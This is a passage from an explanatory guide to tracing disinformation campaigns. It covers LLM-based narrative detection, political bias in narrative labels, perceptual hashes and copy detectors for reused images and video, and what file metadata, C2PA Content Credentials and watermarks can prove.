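| English | 0.499 | 0.388 | 0.590 | 0.438 |
| Hindi | not measured | not measured | 0.569 | 0.535 |
| Portuguese | 0.461 | 0.385 | 0.664 | 0.480 |
| Russian | 0.427 | 0.415 | 0.709 | 0.518 |

Annotator agreement and system scores are not directly comparable, because annotators labelled paragraphs and the systems labelled whole articles. The score for Russian is probably high because all the Russian training articles were about the war, so a system could ignore the climate half of the list. In every language, the best system got a large share of the sub-narratives wrong. It is hard to say how much better a system could do when trained people disagree this often about the right answer.

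A cheaper method would be to embed each narrative's description and look for articles with similar embeddings. *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (2026) similarly uses narrative labels as search queries. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) reports that similarity scores were unsuitable for Telegram posts. Many posts only imply their narrative, so readers need to know the political context to recognize it, and the wording may not resemble the description.

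### Results with newer language models

Large language models have some of this context from their training, and an investigator can give them a list of narratives without labelled examples. Fraile-Hernández, Peñas and Giedemann (2026), in *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging*, tried this with four open models on the 101 English articles of the SemEval test. Their best arrangement prompted the models for the topic, then the narrative, then the sub-narrative, and took a majority vote over 15 runs of the three larger models. It scored 0.556 on narratives and 0.390 on sub-narratives, not far below the best team's 0.590 and 0.438. They tried many arrangements on the same test, so this one might score somewhat lower on new articles.

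Human-written descriptions of the narratives improved results slightly. Descriptions that a language model wrote or rewrote usually gave worse results than the titles alone, because their wording departed from what the annotators had meant. So it is better for investigators who use a model to apply a list to write the definitions by hand.

Rizgelienė and colleagues compared how well a trained classifier and a chatbot detect narratives in Lithuanian, a language with few language tools. They used 1,000 news articles from 2018 to 2024 that people had labelled for eleven narratives, and kept the seven narratives that occurred often enough. Their classifier processes each article twice, once in full and once with only the sentences that another program flagged as using propaganda techniques, such as loaded language. They gave the chatbot, GPT-5.1 Pro, the definition of each narrative and asked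 whether it was present.

The classifier had a higher F1 score than the chatbot on all seven narratives. Rizgelienė and colleagues chose the best of several versions for each narrative after seeing the test results, which favours the classifier. But a single version, which combines two language models, also beat the chatbot on all seven, by 1 to 15 percentage points. The chatbot was more accurate on three narratives, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that almost never flags a rare narrative will be right most of the time.

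Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, reached the opposite result on a broader task. They turned twenty pro-Kremlin narratives into search queries, ran them on four search engines in nine languages in January 2024, and had people judge whether 2,183 of the returned pages supported the narratives. Of these pages, 18% did. Three classifiers trained on these labels scored between 0.47 and 0.51. GPT-5.4, without training examples, scored 0.71 on English translations and 0.73 on the originals. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the small number of supporting pages, 388 across all nine languages. An investigator with hundreds of labelled articles in one language might do better with a trained classifier. For an investigator without them, a large model is the better starting point.

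The models' most common mistake, especially among the smaller ones, was to treat a page about a narrative as supporting it. For instance, they often labelled neutral reports on Russia's law against "gay propaganda" as support. Assis and colleagues saw the same problem when an article quoted an activist to discredit them. The model attributed the activist's view to the article until the researchers told it to look for the author's perspective.

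Precision would also be lower on an ordinary news archive, where fewer articles support the narrative (see the discussion of false alarms). On the English translations, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.69, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the pages that did not support the narrative. If only 1,000 of 100,000 articles supported it, the model would, at the same rates, find 690 of them and wrongly flag about 5,500 others, a precision of 11%. The real figure would probably be higher, since most of the other articles would be about unrelated subjects and easy to reject. Any estimate of how common a narrative is should still correct for these errors, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend.

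Their results also show the limits of judging articles by their publisher. They merged four public lists of Russian propaganda sites and counted every page from those sites as support. This method scored 0.39 and found only 35% of the supporting pages. Of the 251 it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions fail to hurt Russia and backfire on Europe.

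### Framing that changes with the audience

A list of narratives that works in one country may fit another badly. In *Narratives at Conflict*, Sinelnik and Hovy (2024) studied about 8,000 articles in Russian, French, Spanish and Italian that targeted 15 countries. They took the articles from EUvsDisinfo, a database of pro-Kremlin disinformation run by the EU's diplomatic service, and matched those about the same event across languages. They then looked at *framing*, meaning which aspects of an issue an article emphasizes, such as its costs, legality or morality.

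They used two detection programs and counted a frame only if both found it. After leaving out the frames that the programs handled worst, they found a different emphasis in each language:

| Articles | Most characteristic frame |
|---|---|
| Russian | Health and safety |
| French | Morality |
| Spanish | Cultural identity |
| Italian | Relations with other countries and reputation |

Russian-language articles also differed by region. Those published in the Caucasus focused on a lack or supply of resources, those in eastern Europe on economics and law, and those in Central Asia on morality. Outlets in Russia had no single focus.

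The evidence for these particular frames is thin. The two programs chose the same main frame for only 19% of the Russian articles and 10% of the French ones, and both learned their frames from American news. The collection holds 6,564 Russian articles but only 405 French ones. Sinelnik and Hovy concluded that neither method is reliable in a new setting. Their more general finding, that emphasis varies with the audience, is more credible because other evidence agrees with it. Rizgelienė and colleagues cite the Latvian service of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, which selected different stories for its Latvian and Russian versions. One of the 11 Lithuanian narratives, that parts of Lithuania historically belonged to Belarus, has no counterpart among the 11 war narratives in PolyNarrative.

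A tracker tuned on one language can therefore miss propaganda in others, either because its list lacks the local narratives or because the software reads the language poorly. Assis and colleagues measured the second problem. A single multilingual classifier scored 0.266 on English sub-narratives but 0.075 on Hindi ones. When they translated everything into English and used an English-only classifier, the scores were 0.176 for English and 0.173 for Hindi. Translation lowered the English score but made the two nearly equal, which is better for comparing how often a narrative appears in different countries. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues on translated pages, GPT-5.4 scored between 0.60 in Portuguese and 0.82 in Russian. If an investigator found the sanctions narrative twice as often in Russian articles as in Portuguese ones, some of that gap could come from the model.

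In the fertiliser example, the investigator would need to check the list with someone who follows the French press before searching for versions of item D. The Russian post blames sanctions for lost jobs, but a French outlet could use the same closure to argue that the government has betrayed its workers. A label written for the Russian version might not cover that argument.

### Political bias in the labels

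Critics can object that a list of narratives reflects the politics of whoever wrote it. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that theirs gives too much weight to what interests media analysts at Western institutions. One of its labels, "Blaming the war on others rather than the invader", rests on the fact that Russia invaded Ukraine. Another is "Discrediting the West, Diplomacy", and a paragraph criticising a Western government may receive it whether or not the criticism is fair. The questions in SWARM include whether the United States strives for global dominance and whether Western media censor important information. Many people with no connection to Russia would answer yes to both.

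A narrative label therefore describes what an article argues, not why someone wrote it. Tonneau and colleagues state that their labels are not judgements of an author's or publisher's views. In their sample, around 20% of the pages from news sites supported the narrative in question. These pages came from searches designed to find such material, so the share in ordinary news is surely lower. But the narratives clearly circulate well beyond outlets directed from Moscow, so even a correct label is weak evidence of coordination.

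Researchers have three partial answers to the charge of bias. The first is to publish the codebook, which defines each label, as Stefanovitch, Mahmoud and colleagues did for the SemEval articles. A critic can then point to a definition that seems unfair, change it and relabel the articles.

The second is to use several annotators, which limits the influence of any one person and shows which labels depend on opinion. In SWARM, the coders disagreed on 25% of the pages about whether the Russian economy can prosper despite sanctions, but on only 4% of those about whether gay soldiers weaken the Ukrainian army. However, annotators can also agree because they share a bias. This could happen in PolyNarrative, where most annotators came from the researchers' own institutions and all followed the same guidelines.

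The third answer is to apply the same procedure to every side. Fraile-Hernández and colleagues also tested their models on DIPROMATS, a collection of tweets by diplomats from China, Russia, the EU and the United States. Each of the four has its own list of up to six narratives, and the Chinese list includes "China is a benevolent power". PolyNarrative also has a few labels for the other side, such as "Overpraising the West", which occurs in 23 articles, compared with 366 for "Discrediting Ukraine". These counts can't show which side relies more on such claims, because the researchers chose articles that seemed likely to contain something on their list.

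*From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) is about discovering disinformation narratives without a fixed list of them, but a person still has to decide whether a discovered pattern counts as disinformation.

The most useful safeguard is a comparison group. The investigator applies the same labels to the suspect outlets, to ordinary newspapers in the same country and to outlets with the opposite politics, and publishes the rate for each group. The list of labels also has to be broad enough. Labels about the war in Ukraine would have matched few articles on Entorno Diario, the site that DiResta links to the Pentagon. A label for the claim that China's presence harms Latin America would have matched many of them, but also articles in independent newspapers whose editors hold the same view. The investigator would then need copied text, publication times or payment records to distinguish the site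 from those newspapers.

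## Tracing reused images and video

A photograph can link two articles even after an operator has translated and rewritten the text. In the fertiliser example, item D shares almost no wording with item A, but both carry the same photograph of the factory gate. Matching the photographs would also expose the false caption in D, which places the scene in France.

Investigators find reused images with perceptual hashes and copy-detection descriptors. Saving a picture again as a JPEG changes most of its bytes, so comparing the files directly would not work. A *perceptual hash* is a short code computed from an image, and it changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image. A *copy-detection descriptor* is an image embedding from a model trained to recognise edited copies of the same picture.

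### How a perceptual hash works

The best-known perceptual hash is pHash. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used it to remove duplicates from a collection of pictures for training image generators. Their version has five steps:

1. Convert the picture to greyscale.
2. Shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves 1,024 brightness values.
3. Apply a *cosine transform*, which replaces these values with the strengths of 1,024 wave patterns. The patterns range from slow changes across the whole picture to the finest detail.
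4. Keep only the 8 by 8 block that holds the 64 slowest patterns.
5. Find the median of these 64 numbers and write 1 for each number above it and 0 for each of the others. The result is a code of 64 bits.

The transform is easier to follow for a single row of four pixels, x₀ to x₃. The strength of wave *k* is

X_k = Σ x_n · cos(πk(n + ½)/4)

where the sum runs over the four pixels. Take the row 10, 10, 200, 200, which is dark on the left and bright on the right. Its four strengths are 420, −248, 0 and 103. Adding 20 to every pixel raises the first strength to 500 and leaves the other three as they were, because the cosines in each of those waves add up to zero. This is why brightening a picture hardly affects its hash. Recompression mainly alters the finest patterns, which step 4 discards.

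Mirroring the row gives 200, 200, 10, 10, and the strengths become 420, 248, 0 and −103. The second and fourth have changed sign. In a whole picture, mirroring reverses the sign of half of the 64 numbers, which changes about half of the bits.

A program compares two hashes by their *Hamming distance*, the number of bits in which they differ. The hashes 1011 and 1001, for example, have a distance of 1.

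Meta's PDQ works in a similar way but keeps more detail. It starts from a filtered greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels and produces a 256-bit hash and a quality score (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*). A low score indicates that the picture has too little detail for a reliable hash, as with a nearly blank page.

Hashes take up little storage. If each of the 15 million articles in CheckFirst's Pravda collection had one picture, the pHash codes would total 120 megabytes and the PDQ codes 480 megabytes. Teams can also exchange hashes instead of pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues computed PDQ and pHash for the same 200 files on two different types of computer and got identical codes, although two less common types of hash differed.

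### How often unrelated pictures match

Suppose an investigator counts two pHash codes as a match if they differ in at most 10 bits. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible codes (about 18.4 billion billion), about 184 billion lie within 10 bits of any given code, so two random codes match about once in 100 million pairs. The chance of a match grows quickly with the threshold. The last column of the table applies that chance to a collection of 200,000 pictures, which form about 20 billion pairs.

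| Largest distance that counts as a match | Chance for two random codes | Accidental matches among 200,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 1 in 220 billion | Probably none |
| 10 bits | 1 in 100 million | About 200 |
| 14 bits | 1 in 280,000 | About 71,000 |

A common threshold for PDQ is a difference of at most 31 of the 256 bits. About one in 10³⁷ pairs of random codes would be that close.

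Ordinary photographs come close to this random behaviour. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared a million Flickr pictures with 50 others each. The average pHash distance was 31.4 bits, compared with 32 for coin tosses, and the distances varied only slightly more than they would for coin tosses. But the closest pair of pHash codes was only 6 bits apart, which coin tosses would produce in about one in 4,400 such tests. The closest PDQ codes were 10 bits apart. Some close pairs may have been near-copies, because McKeown and Buchanan had removed only files that were identical byte for byte.

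Pictures with the same simple layout are a much bigger problem. Aubin and colleagues found groups of unrelated images whose pHash codes were one bit apart. In one group, each picture showed a small object on a plain background, such as a bee, a coffee mug or a motocross rider. Another group showed products on white backgrounds, including a shoe and a memory card. pHash shrinks each picture and discards its fine detail, which leaves little more than a dark spot on a light background.

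A shared frame or logo also makes the hashes of unrelated pictures more alike. When McKeown and Buchanan added the same black border to every photograph, the average pHash distance between unrelated ones fell from 31.4 to 27.4 bits. With a small logo in the corner instead, it fell to 30.1. Some Telegram channels stamp a logo on everything they post, so an investigator should trim borders and cover known logos before hashing.

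### Copy-detection descriptors and general embeddings

Copy detectors learn from examples which changes to ignore. SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) trains on pictures paired with edited copies, much as encoders that match translations train on sentences paired with their translations. An additional term in the training formula pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart, so that one threshold works for many kinds of image. The version that Aubin and colleagues used turns each picture into 512 numbers, which a program compares by cosine similarity.

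Aubin and colleagues ran SSCD after pHash had removed about 21.6 million duplicates, and it found another 5.2 million, including copies that had been flipped, cropped or watermarked or had a changed background. They used a threshold of 0.75, which SSCD's developers recommend because it gave 90% precision on a standard test set. Aubin and colleagues inspected sample pairs and found that those above 0.75 were consistently near-copies, while those below were usually different pictures of similar things.

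CLIP, one of the most widely used general embedding models, was trained to match pictures with their captions. Two photographers at the same factory gate will take pictures with much the same caption, so CLIP gives the pictures similar embeddings. This helps with finding pictures of a factory gate but is a drawback for finding copies of one particular photograph.

Invented scores for the fertiliser example show the difference:

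| Pair | What happened to the picture | PDQ distance (match: 31 or less) | SSCD score (match: 0.75 or more) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Recompressed | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| A and C | Made smaller | 8 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| A and D | Cropped to remove the sign | 92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| A and E | A different photograph of the same gate | 120 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

PDQ finds B and C but misses the cropped picture in D. SSCD finds all three copies and rejects E, the local newspaper's own photograph. No CLIP threshold can accept D and reject E, because E scores higher than D.

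### Which edits each method can handle

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 image fingerprinting methods, including both hashes and embeddings. They collected 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings, applied 35 kinds of edit to 2,000 of them, and used each method to search the collection for the originals. Their employer develops software for tracing the origin of content but made none of the methods they tested.

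Each percentage in the table is the share of edited copies for which the program ranked the original first. The details on flips and small logos come from the other two studies. DINOv2 is a general embedding like CLIP, but it was trained without captions. ISCC is a hash defined in an international standard.

| Edit | Perceptual hashes | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Recompression | Almost all copies found | Almost all copies found |
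| Resizing | Almost all copies found | Almost all copies found |
| Crop to 70% of the width and height | PDQ 0%, ISCC 12% | SSCD 98%, DINOv2 91% |
| Flip | PDQ works only if the program also checks the mirrored hash | SSCD found flipped copies that pHash missed |
| Wide plain border | Only ISCC works (100%), because it trims borders first | DINOv2 works |
| Small logo and text in a corner | PDQ differs by 26 bits on average, so most copies still match | Little effect expected |
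| Caption added in the style of a meme | Depends on how much of the picture the caption covers | DINOv2 works |
| Screenshot that contains the picture | 0% | 18% for the best method |
| Part of the picture replaced, by AI or by hand | PDQ 75%, ISCC 50% | SSCD 98%, DINOv2 93% |

Hashes fail on crops because cropping stretches what is left across the whole 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 grid, which alters every wave pattern. Even small changes to the frame matter, as the average distances measured by McKeown and Buchanan show:

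| Edit | pHash distance (of 64 bits) | PDQ distance (of 256 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality cut to 30% | 0.3 | 2 |
| Enlarged by half | 0.1 | 6 |
| 5% cut from each edge | 11 | 83 |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 17 | 101 |
| Mirrored | 31 | 127 |
| Unrelated picture, for comparison | 31 | 128 |

The mirrored pictures are as far from their originals as unrelated pictures are, as the calculation for the row of four pixels predicts. Relative to hash length, PDQ does worse than pHash on the slight crop, probably because it also keeps finer patterns, which shift more easily. A threshold of 31 bits would miss most of these crops. An investigator can find mirrored copies with little extra computation by hashing each picture and its mirror image, but there are too many possible crops to hash them all.

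Ranking the original first is only half the task, because a search always returns something, even for a picture with no original in the collection. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore also set a threshold for each method that would accept about one unrelated pair in 10 million. With 98,985 pictures to search, this gives roughly one false match for every 100 searches with a picture that is not in the collection. The results cover all the edits together:

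| Method | Original ranked first | Ranked first and above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection competition | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| SSCD | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2, larger version | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| PDQ, also checking mirrored and rotated versions | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| PDQ | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| pHash | 56.3% | 37.3% |
| CLIP | 86.4% | 35.6% |

CLIP ranks images well but is the worst of the methods at deciding whether two images match. A threshold strict enough to exclude other pictures of similar things also excludes most edited copies. At a slightly looser setting, the researchers also tested 1,000 different photographs of products already in the collection. No method matched more than 0.7% of them to the first photograph, so with a well-chosen threshold, a case like item E should seldom cause a false match.

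These averages give each of the 35 edits the same weight, but operators resize and recompress far more often than they rotate. Hashes would therefore do better on an ordinary set of reposted pictures than they do in the table. The white backgrounds of product photographs also make some edits harder to handle, and others easier, than they would be in news pictures. On a second test set, SSCD's lead over DINOv2 was much larger, but the edits in that set were made with the same software as those in SSCD's training data.

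How the researchers treated near-copies mattered more than which method they used. Product catalogues reuse designs, such as the same artwork on several phone cases. When the researchers counted these variants as different pictures, no method found more than 24% of the edited copies, because each method's threshold had to be strict enough to separate the variants. News photographs pose the same problem when an agency sells ten frames of one handshake. An investigator should decide beforehand whether two frames taken a second apart count as the same picture.

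Nearly all matching methods fail on screenshots because the wanted picture fills only part of the frame, and one code or embedding describes the whole frame. One remedy is to describe many small points instead, since a photograph inside a screenshot keeps many of its points. Matatov, Naaman and Amir (2022), in *Dataset and Case Studies for Visual Near-Duplicates Detection*, built a search tool for social media with 2.29 million images from Reddit and 4chan. They did not use pHash because they wanted to find heavily edited copies. One of their three methods records up to 200 distinctive points in each picture, such as corners, and counts how many recur in another.

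A neural network trained on pairs of news pictures reached 97.3% accuracy. Half of those pairs were copies, though, so its precision would be far lower on an ordinary archive, where copies are rarer.

Checking individual points is less useful as a second test of matches that an embedding has already found. When Kazempourradi and colleagues added this check to DINOv2 and held the number of false matches steady, the share of copies found did not improve (60.9% with the check, 61.2% without). Most of the remaining false matches were variants of the same design, which share the same distinctive points.

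### The tweet screenshot that matched other tweets

Matatov, Naaman and Amir (2022), in *Stop the [Image] Steal*, examined the 40 images that supporters of the false voter-fraud claims about the 2020 US election shared most on Twitter. They used a collection that included pHash codes for 167,696 images and videos. In the main analysis, they counted two images as the same only if their codes were identical. They then repeated the matching with a looser threshold of 14 bits, which was recommended in an earlier test of edited pictures.

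For 39 of the images, the looser threshold added an average of 15.5 shares, a tiny number for images with more than 1,000 shares each. The remaining image, a screenshot of a tweet, gained 1,604 shares, all of them false matches with screenshots of other tweets. Tweets share a layout, and their words are unreadable once the program shrinks the screenshots to 32 by 32 pixels.

Chance alone would also have produced some errors at this threshold. The collection contained 109,310 different codes. If they had been random, each of the 40 images would have had about a 1 in 3 chance of matching at least one.

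Exact matching also made an error, treating two almost identical images, ranked ninth and tenth, as different. It still worked well on Twitter, largely because retweets reuse the same file, which left few edited versions to miss. Supporters of the claims retweeted the most popular image 10,424 times, but it appeared in only 11 original tweets. Matching images from a network like Pravda would need a threshold above zero, because the network republishes pictures on its own sites and may resize or recompress them.

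Images of text are common in political campaigns. Of the 40 popular images, 16 were pictures of text, such as quotations and document screenshots, and only one was a captioned meme. None of the photographs had been manipulated. Matatov and colleagues conclude that reading the text in images could be an important tool against misinformation. Reading the text would also have immediately distinguished the tweet screenshots from one another.

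Twelve of the 40 images came from online articles or television. Matching pictures, like matching text, often have an innocent explanation, such as both outlets buying the same agency photograph. A match is stronger evidence of copying if both versions have the same unusual crop or added arrow.

False matches increase with the number of comparisons. Assuming random pHash codes, a messaging service that compared a billion pictures a day with a list of 100,000 known ones would get about a million false matches a day at a threshold of 10 bits and about 350 million at 14 bits. People who know the method can also alter a picture so that it no longer matches. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) estimates that the looser thresholds needed to make this harder would probably lead to more than a billion flagged pictures a day. An investigator working on a much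 smaller scale, checking 15 million Pravda pictures against 1,000 known ones, would get about 150 false matches at 10 bits, few enough to look through by hand.

### Recaptioned and translated memes

A meme combines a picture with a few words, and either can change without the other. Someone could post a photograph of a factory gate with a Russian caption reading "340 jobs lost to sanctions", and someone else could repost it with a Spanish caption. A third person might use the same photograph for a joke about Monday mornings.

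Fingerprints depend little on the words in an image. Aubin and colleagues show two quotation images with the same portrait and entirely different texts. SSCD scored the pair 0.91, and their pHash codes were 4 bits apart, so both methods counted them as copies. SSCD also gave 0.92 to two bar charts that shared a template but showed unrelated data, though their pHash codes differed by 20 bits. These errors suggest that a meme would often still match after its caption was translated, although Aubin and colleagues did not test this. A longer caption or a bigger text box would disturb the match more.

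An investigator should therefore compare the words and the picture separately:

1. Run text recognition software to find the words in the image and read them.
2. Cover the areas that contain text, in the same way for every image, and compute the hash or descriptor from the rest.
3. Compare the texts with a multilingual encoder, as for translated articles, and check names and figures separately.
4. Look at the two results together.

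| Picture | Text | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same meaning, another language | One meme is probably a translation of the other, or both come from a third |
| Same | Different meaning | Two people used the same photograph or template, which is weak evidence of a link |
| Different | Same meaning | A shared slogan, to be treated like any other short text |

The third step is the least reliable. Text recognition makes mistakes with decorative lettering and words on a busy background, and a misread figure can look like a deliberate change. Captions are also so short that two people can write the same one independently. A shared error, such as the wrong figure of 340 workers, is better evidence of copying, as it is with articles.

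Popular meme templates need the same caution as agency photographs. Thousands of unconnected people use them, so a shared image is useful evidence of a connection only if it is rare.

### Video and sound

vPDQ, the simplest method, treats a video as a series of pictures. It computes a PDQ hash for each sampled frame, one per second in the benchmark. To compare two videos, it counts the frames in the first whose hashes are within 31 bits of the hash of any frame in the second. If 30 of 40 frames match, the score is 75%. vPDQ ignores the order of the frames, so it can match a video even if someone has rearranged the scenes. It shares PDQ's weaknesses, so a crop that changes every frame's hash prevents a match.

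TMK (temporal match kernel) takes the PDQ values of all frames before they are rounded to 0 and 1 and combines them into one fixed-size record. Part of the record is the plain average over the video. The rest weights each frame by waves of different frequencies, so the record also reflects when things happen. For a five-second clip, the TMK record takes up about 263 kilobytes and the vPDQ hashes about 157 bytes.

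Kazempourradi and colleagues compared these methods with embeddings averaged over all sampled frames. They had 120 five-second clips, put them through 24 kinds of edit and searched a collection of 443. The table shows how often each method ranked the right clip first:

| Edit | vPDQ | TMK | DINOv2, averaged | SSCD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop to 50% | 0% | 2% | 92% | 98% |
| Half the clip inserted into another video | 34% | 58% | 96% | 95% |
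| Simulated recording of a screen | 0% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Shown small inside another video | 0% | 0% | 20% | 11% |
| All edits and unedited copies | 63% | 78% | 95% | 96% |

The ranking of the methods changes when the program has to decide whether a clip is a match. At a threshold meant to allow false matches for 1% of unrelated clips, TMK found 63% of the copies, vPDQ 58%, and the averaged embeddings 54% (SSCD) and 55% (DINOv2). The embeddings needed strict thresholds because many clips came from the same few films, and scenes from one film have similar averages. News footage would present a similar difficulty, because many videos of the same speech look alike from start to finish. The thresholds for these four methods falsely matched between 3.2% and 6.6% of unrelated clips, rather than the intended 1%. They were set using only 20 unrelated clips, so the figures are a rough guide.

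Comparing embeddings frame by frame instead of averaging them shows which part of a video someone reused. In the benchmark, SSCD and DINOv2 placed every 2.5-second excerpt within a second of its true position. If a propaganda video contains ten seconds from an old news report, an investigator can find the report and check its date and place.

Videos can also be linked by their soundtracks. Chromaprint, an open-source program that identifies recordings, found the right track from a five-second excerpt in every case and usually located the excerpt to within half a second. But raising the pitch by two semitones cut its success rate to about 1%. Matching both sound and picture helps when an operator translates a video, because subtitles leave the sound unchanged and dubbing leaves the picture unchanged.

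### Pictures that AI has edited or redrawn

An operator can ask an image model to change part of a photograph, such as the sign on the factory gate. Most of the picture stays the same, so a search often still finds the original. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this with 6,000 pictures, each with an edited patch covering 1% to 25% of the image. The edits included AI inpainting (a model fills the patch with invented content), pasted objects, new text and new colours.

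The rankings held up well, as the table of edits shows, but scores fell as the patch grew. SSCD's score stayed above the threshold in 99% of cases when the patch covered 1% of the picture, but in only 33% when it covered 25%. An investigator who suspects a large edit should therefore look at the top few results even if their scores are too low to count as matches.

Once an investigator finds the original, a program can line up the two pictures by their distinctive points and mark the areas that differ. Comparing blurred pixels worked best overall, with an F1 of 0.75 for finding the altered pixels. Replaced text was easiest to find (0.93). AI inpainting was hardest (0.56) because a model that fills in a plain background well changes few pixels noticeably. For the factory gate, the comparison would probably reveal a new name on the sign, which matters more to the investigator than a retouched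 patch of sky.

A reused photograph is harder to trace when an operator has an image model redraw the whole scene, for example from a slightly different angle or in the style of a painting. The new picture may keep the gate, the people and their positions but share hardly any pixels with the old one. Hashes will usually miss the match, and copy detectors often will too, since their developers trained them on edits like crops and filters. A general embedding such as CLIP may still place the two pictures close together, but it does the same for any two pictures of people at a factory gate.

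Once an investigator has a suspicious picture and a possible original, *EditTrack* (2025) tests whether an AI editing model made one from the other and, if so, which model. It runs editing models again and measures how similar the resulting pictures are, much like the attempt to identify CopyCop's language model by having candidate models rewrite its articles. In its developers' tests, with five editing models and six sets of pictures, it did better than five existing methods.

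*EditTrack* works on pairs of images and runs image models on each pair, so it is unsuited to searching millions of pictures. The investigator first needs to find candidates with a general embedding, and perhaps narrow them down using the article's text. The original must also be in the collection. If the operator redrew a private photograph, or had a model generate the scene from a written description, the investigator will have no original to find. The remaining clues are then the text around the picture and any watermark or signed record that the image generator left in the file.

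## What metadata, signed provenance records and watermarks can show

When an investigator has a suspicious picture but no original to compare it with, the file may still hold information about its origin. Cameras and editing programs write some of this information into metadata fields, which anyone can change. Some devices and AI services add a signed provenance record, which a program can check for tampering. Some AI companies hide a signal, called a watermark, in the picture, sound or text itself.

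### Ordinary file metadata

Cameras usually record their model and the time of exposure in the photo file, and phones often add the coordinates. Editing software may add its name and the time it last saved the file. News agencies enter a caption and a credit in fields defined by IPTC, the news industry's standards body. Office documents often keep the user names of the author and of the last person to save them.

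In the fertiliser example, the capture time would be the most useful field. If the photograph in item A was taken three years before the plant closed, the people at the gate cannot be there because of the closure.

A screenshot contains none of the original file's metadata fields, and many websites discard them when they recompress an upload. Free software can also rewrite any of these fields in seconds. Metadata that contradicts a publisher's story is therefore stronger evidence than metadata that supports it, because an operator who edits the fields will normally make them fit the story.

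In June 2016, a persona called Guccifer 2.0, who claimed to be a lone Romanian, published documents that hackers had stolen from US Democrats. The metadata of one Word file gave the last person to save it as "Феликс Эдмундович", the first name and patronymic of Felix Dzerzhinsky, the founder of the Soviet secret police. This cast doubt on the Romanian story, but anyone can type any name into Word's settings, including someone who wants to implicate Russia. Stronger evidence came in July 2018, when a US indictment charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers. It alleged that someone had used a server in Moscow to search for phrases from the persona's first post hours before it was published.

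Web pages can give away similar details, such as the post numbers that exposed false publication dates on two sites linked to Doppelganger.

### How Content Credentials work

*Content Credentials* are signed provenance records that follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Suppose that a camera with this feature takes the photograph of the factory gate:

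1. The camera collects statements about the picture, such as its own model, the time and perhaps the place.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file. Unlike a perceptual hash, this code changes completely if a single byte changes. It ties the record to this exact file, so the standard calls it a *hard binding*.
3. The camera puts the statements and the hash into a *manifest* and signs it with a secret key. It attaches a certificate, in which a recognised issuer vouches for the owner of the key.
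4. An editor crops the picture in software that supports the standard. The software writes and signs a new manifest with a new hash, and keeps the old manifest as part of the history.
5. A reader's program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also checks the signature and whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

If someone changes even one pixel of a signed picture, or a statement in its manifest, without signing again, the check fails. But anyone can delete the manifest, which leaves a file with no provenance record. Recompressing or resizing the picture also breaks the hard binding, even when nobody means to deceive.

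The standard therefore allows a second link, the *soft binding*, which survives some changes to the file. As Kazempourradi and colleagues explain, it is either a fingerprint computed from the content, such as a perceptual hash, or a watermark that carries a key. A program computes the fingerprint or reads the key, looks it up in a repository and retrieves the lost manifest. In September 2026 the C2PA's list of soft-binding methods had 53 entries, 44 of them watermarks and nine fingerprints.

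A soft binding is weaker evidence than a hard one, and the standard forbids using it in place of a hard one. The retrieved manifest describes the registered original, and the copy may have changed since then. A false match would attach an unrelated picture's history to the copy. The lookup also fails if nobody registered the original.

### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed the statements it contains about a file, and that the file has not changed since. The truth of the statements depends on the signer. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing a fake. RT could sign its own pictures, and a valid signature would show only that they came from RT.

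Signing devices can also have flaws. The Wikipedia article *Content Credentials* describes one, discovered in 2025 in Nikon's Z6 III camera, that let users combine an authentic photograph with other material and still get a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates.

| What the check finds | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record signed by a camera | The file has not changed since the camera signed it | Whether the scene was staged, and whether the article's caption is right |
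| Valid record signed by an AI company | The company's system made or processed the file | Who used the system, and how much it changed |
| Record that no longer fits the file | The file changed after signing | Whether someone forged something or a website recompressed the picture |
| Record recovered through a soft binding | The file probably derives from a registered original | What has changed since, and whether the match is right |
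| No record | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

In the fertiliser example, a camera record with coordinates in northern Spain would contradict the caption of item D, which places the scene in France. It would not show whether sanctions closed the plant.

An AI company's record on a picture does not always mean that the scene is invented. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's record on a picture file means that Claude, its AI model, made or processed the file. Someone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could therefore pass it through an AI tool and point to the record.

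A missing record is weak evidence of a fake because most genuine pictures have none either. Suppose that 98% of genuine news pictures and 99% of faked ones reach the investigator without a record. If the investigator had put the chance of a fake at 10%, the missing record raises it only to 10.1%. If 95% of genuine pictures kept their records and the figure for fakes stayed the same, a missing record would raise the chance to 69%. No general source of news pictures comes close to that share, partly because uploading a picture often removes its record.

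### What platforms do with the records

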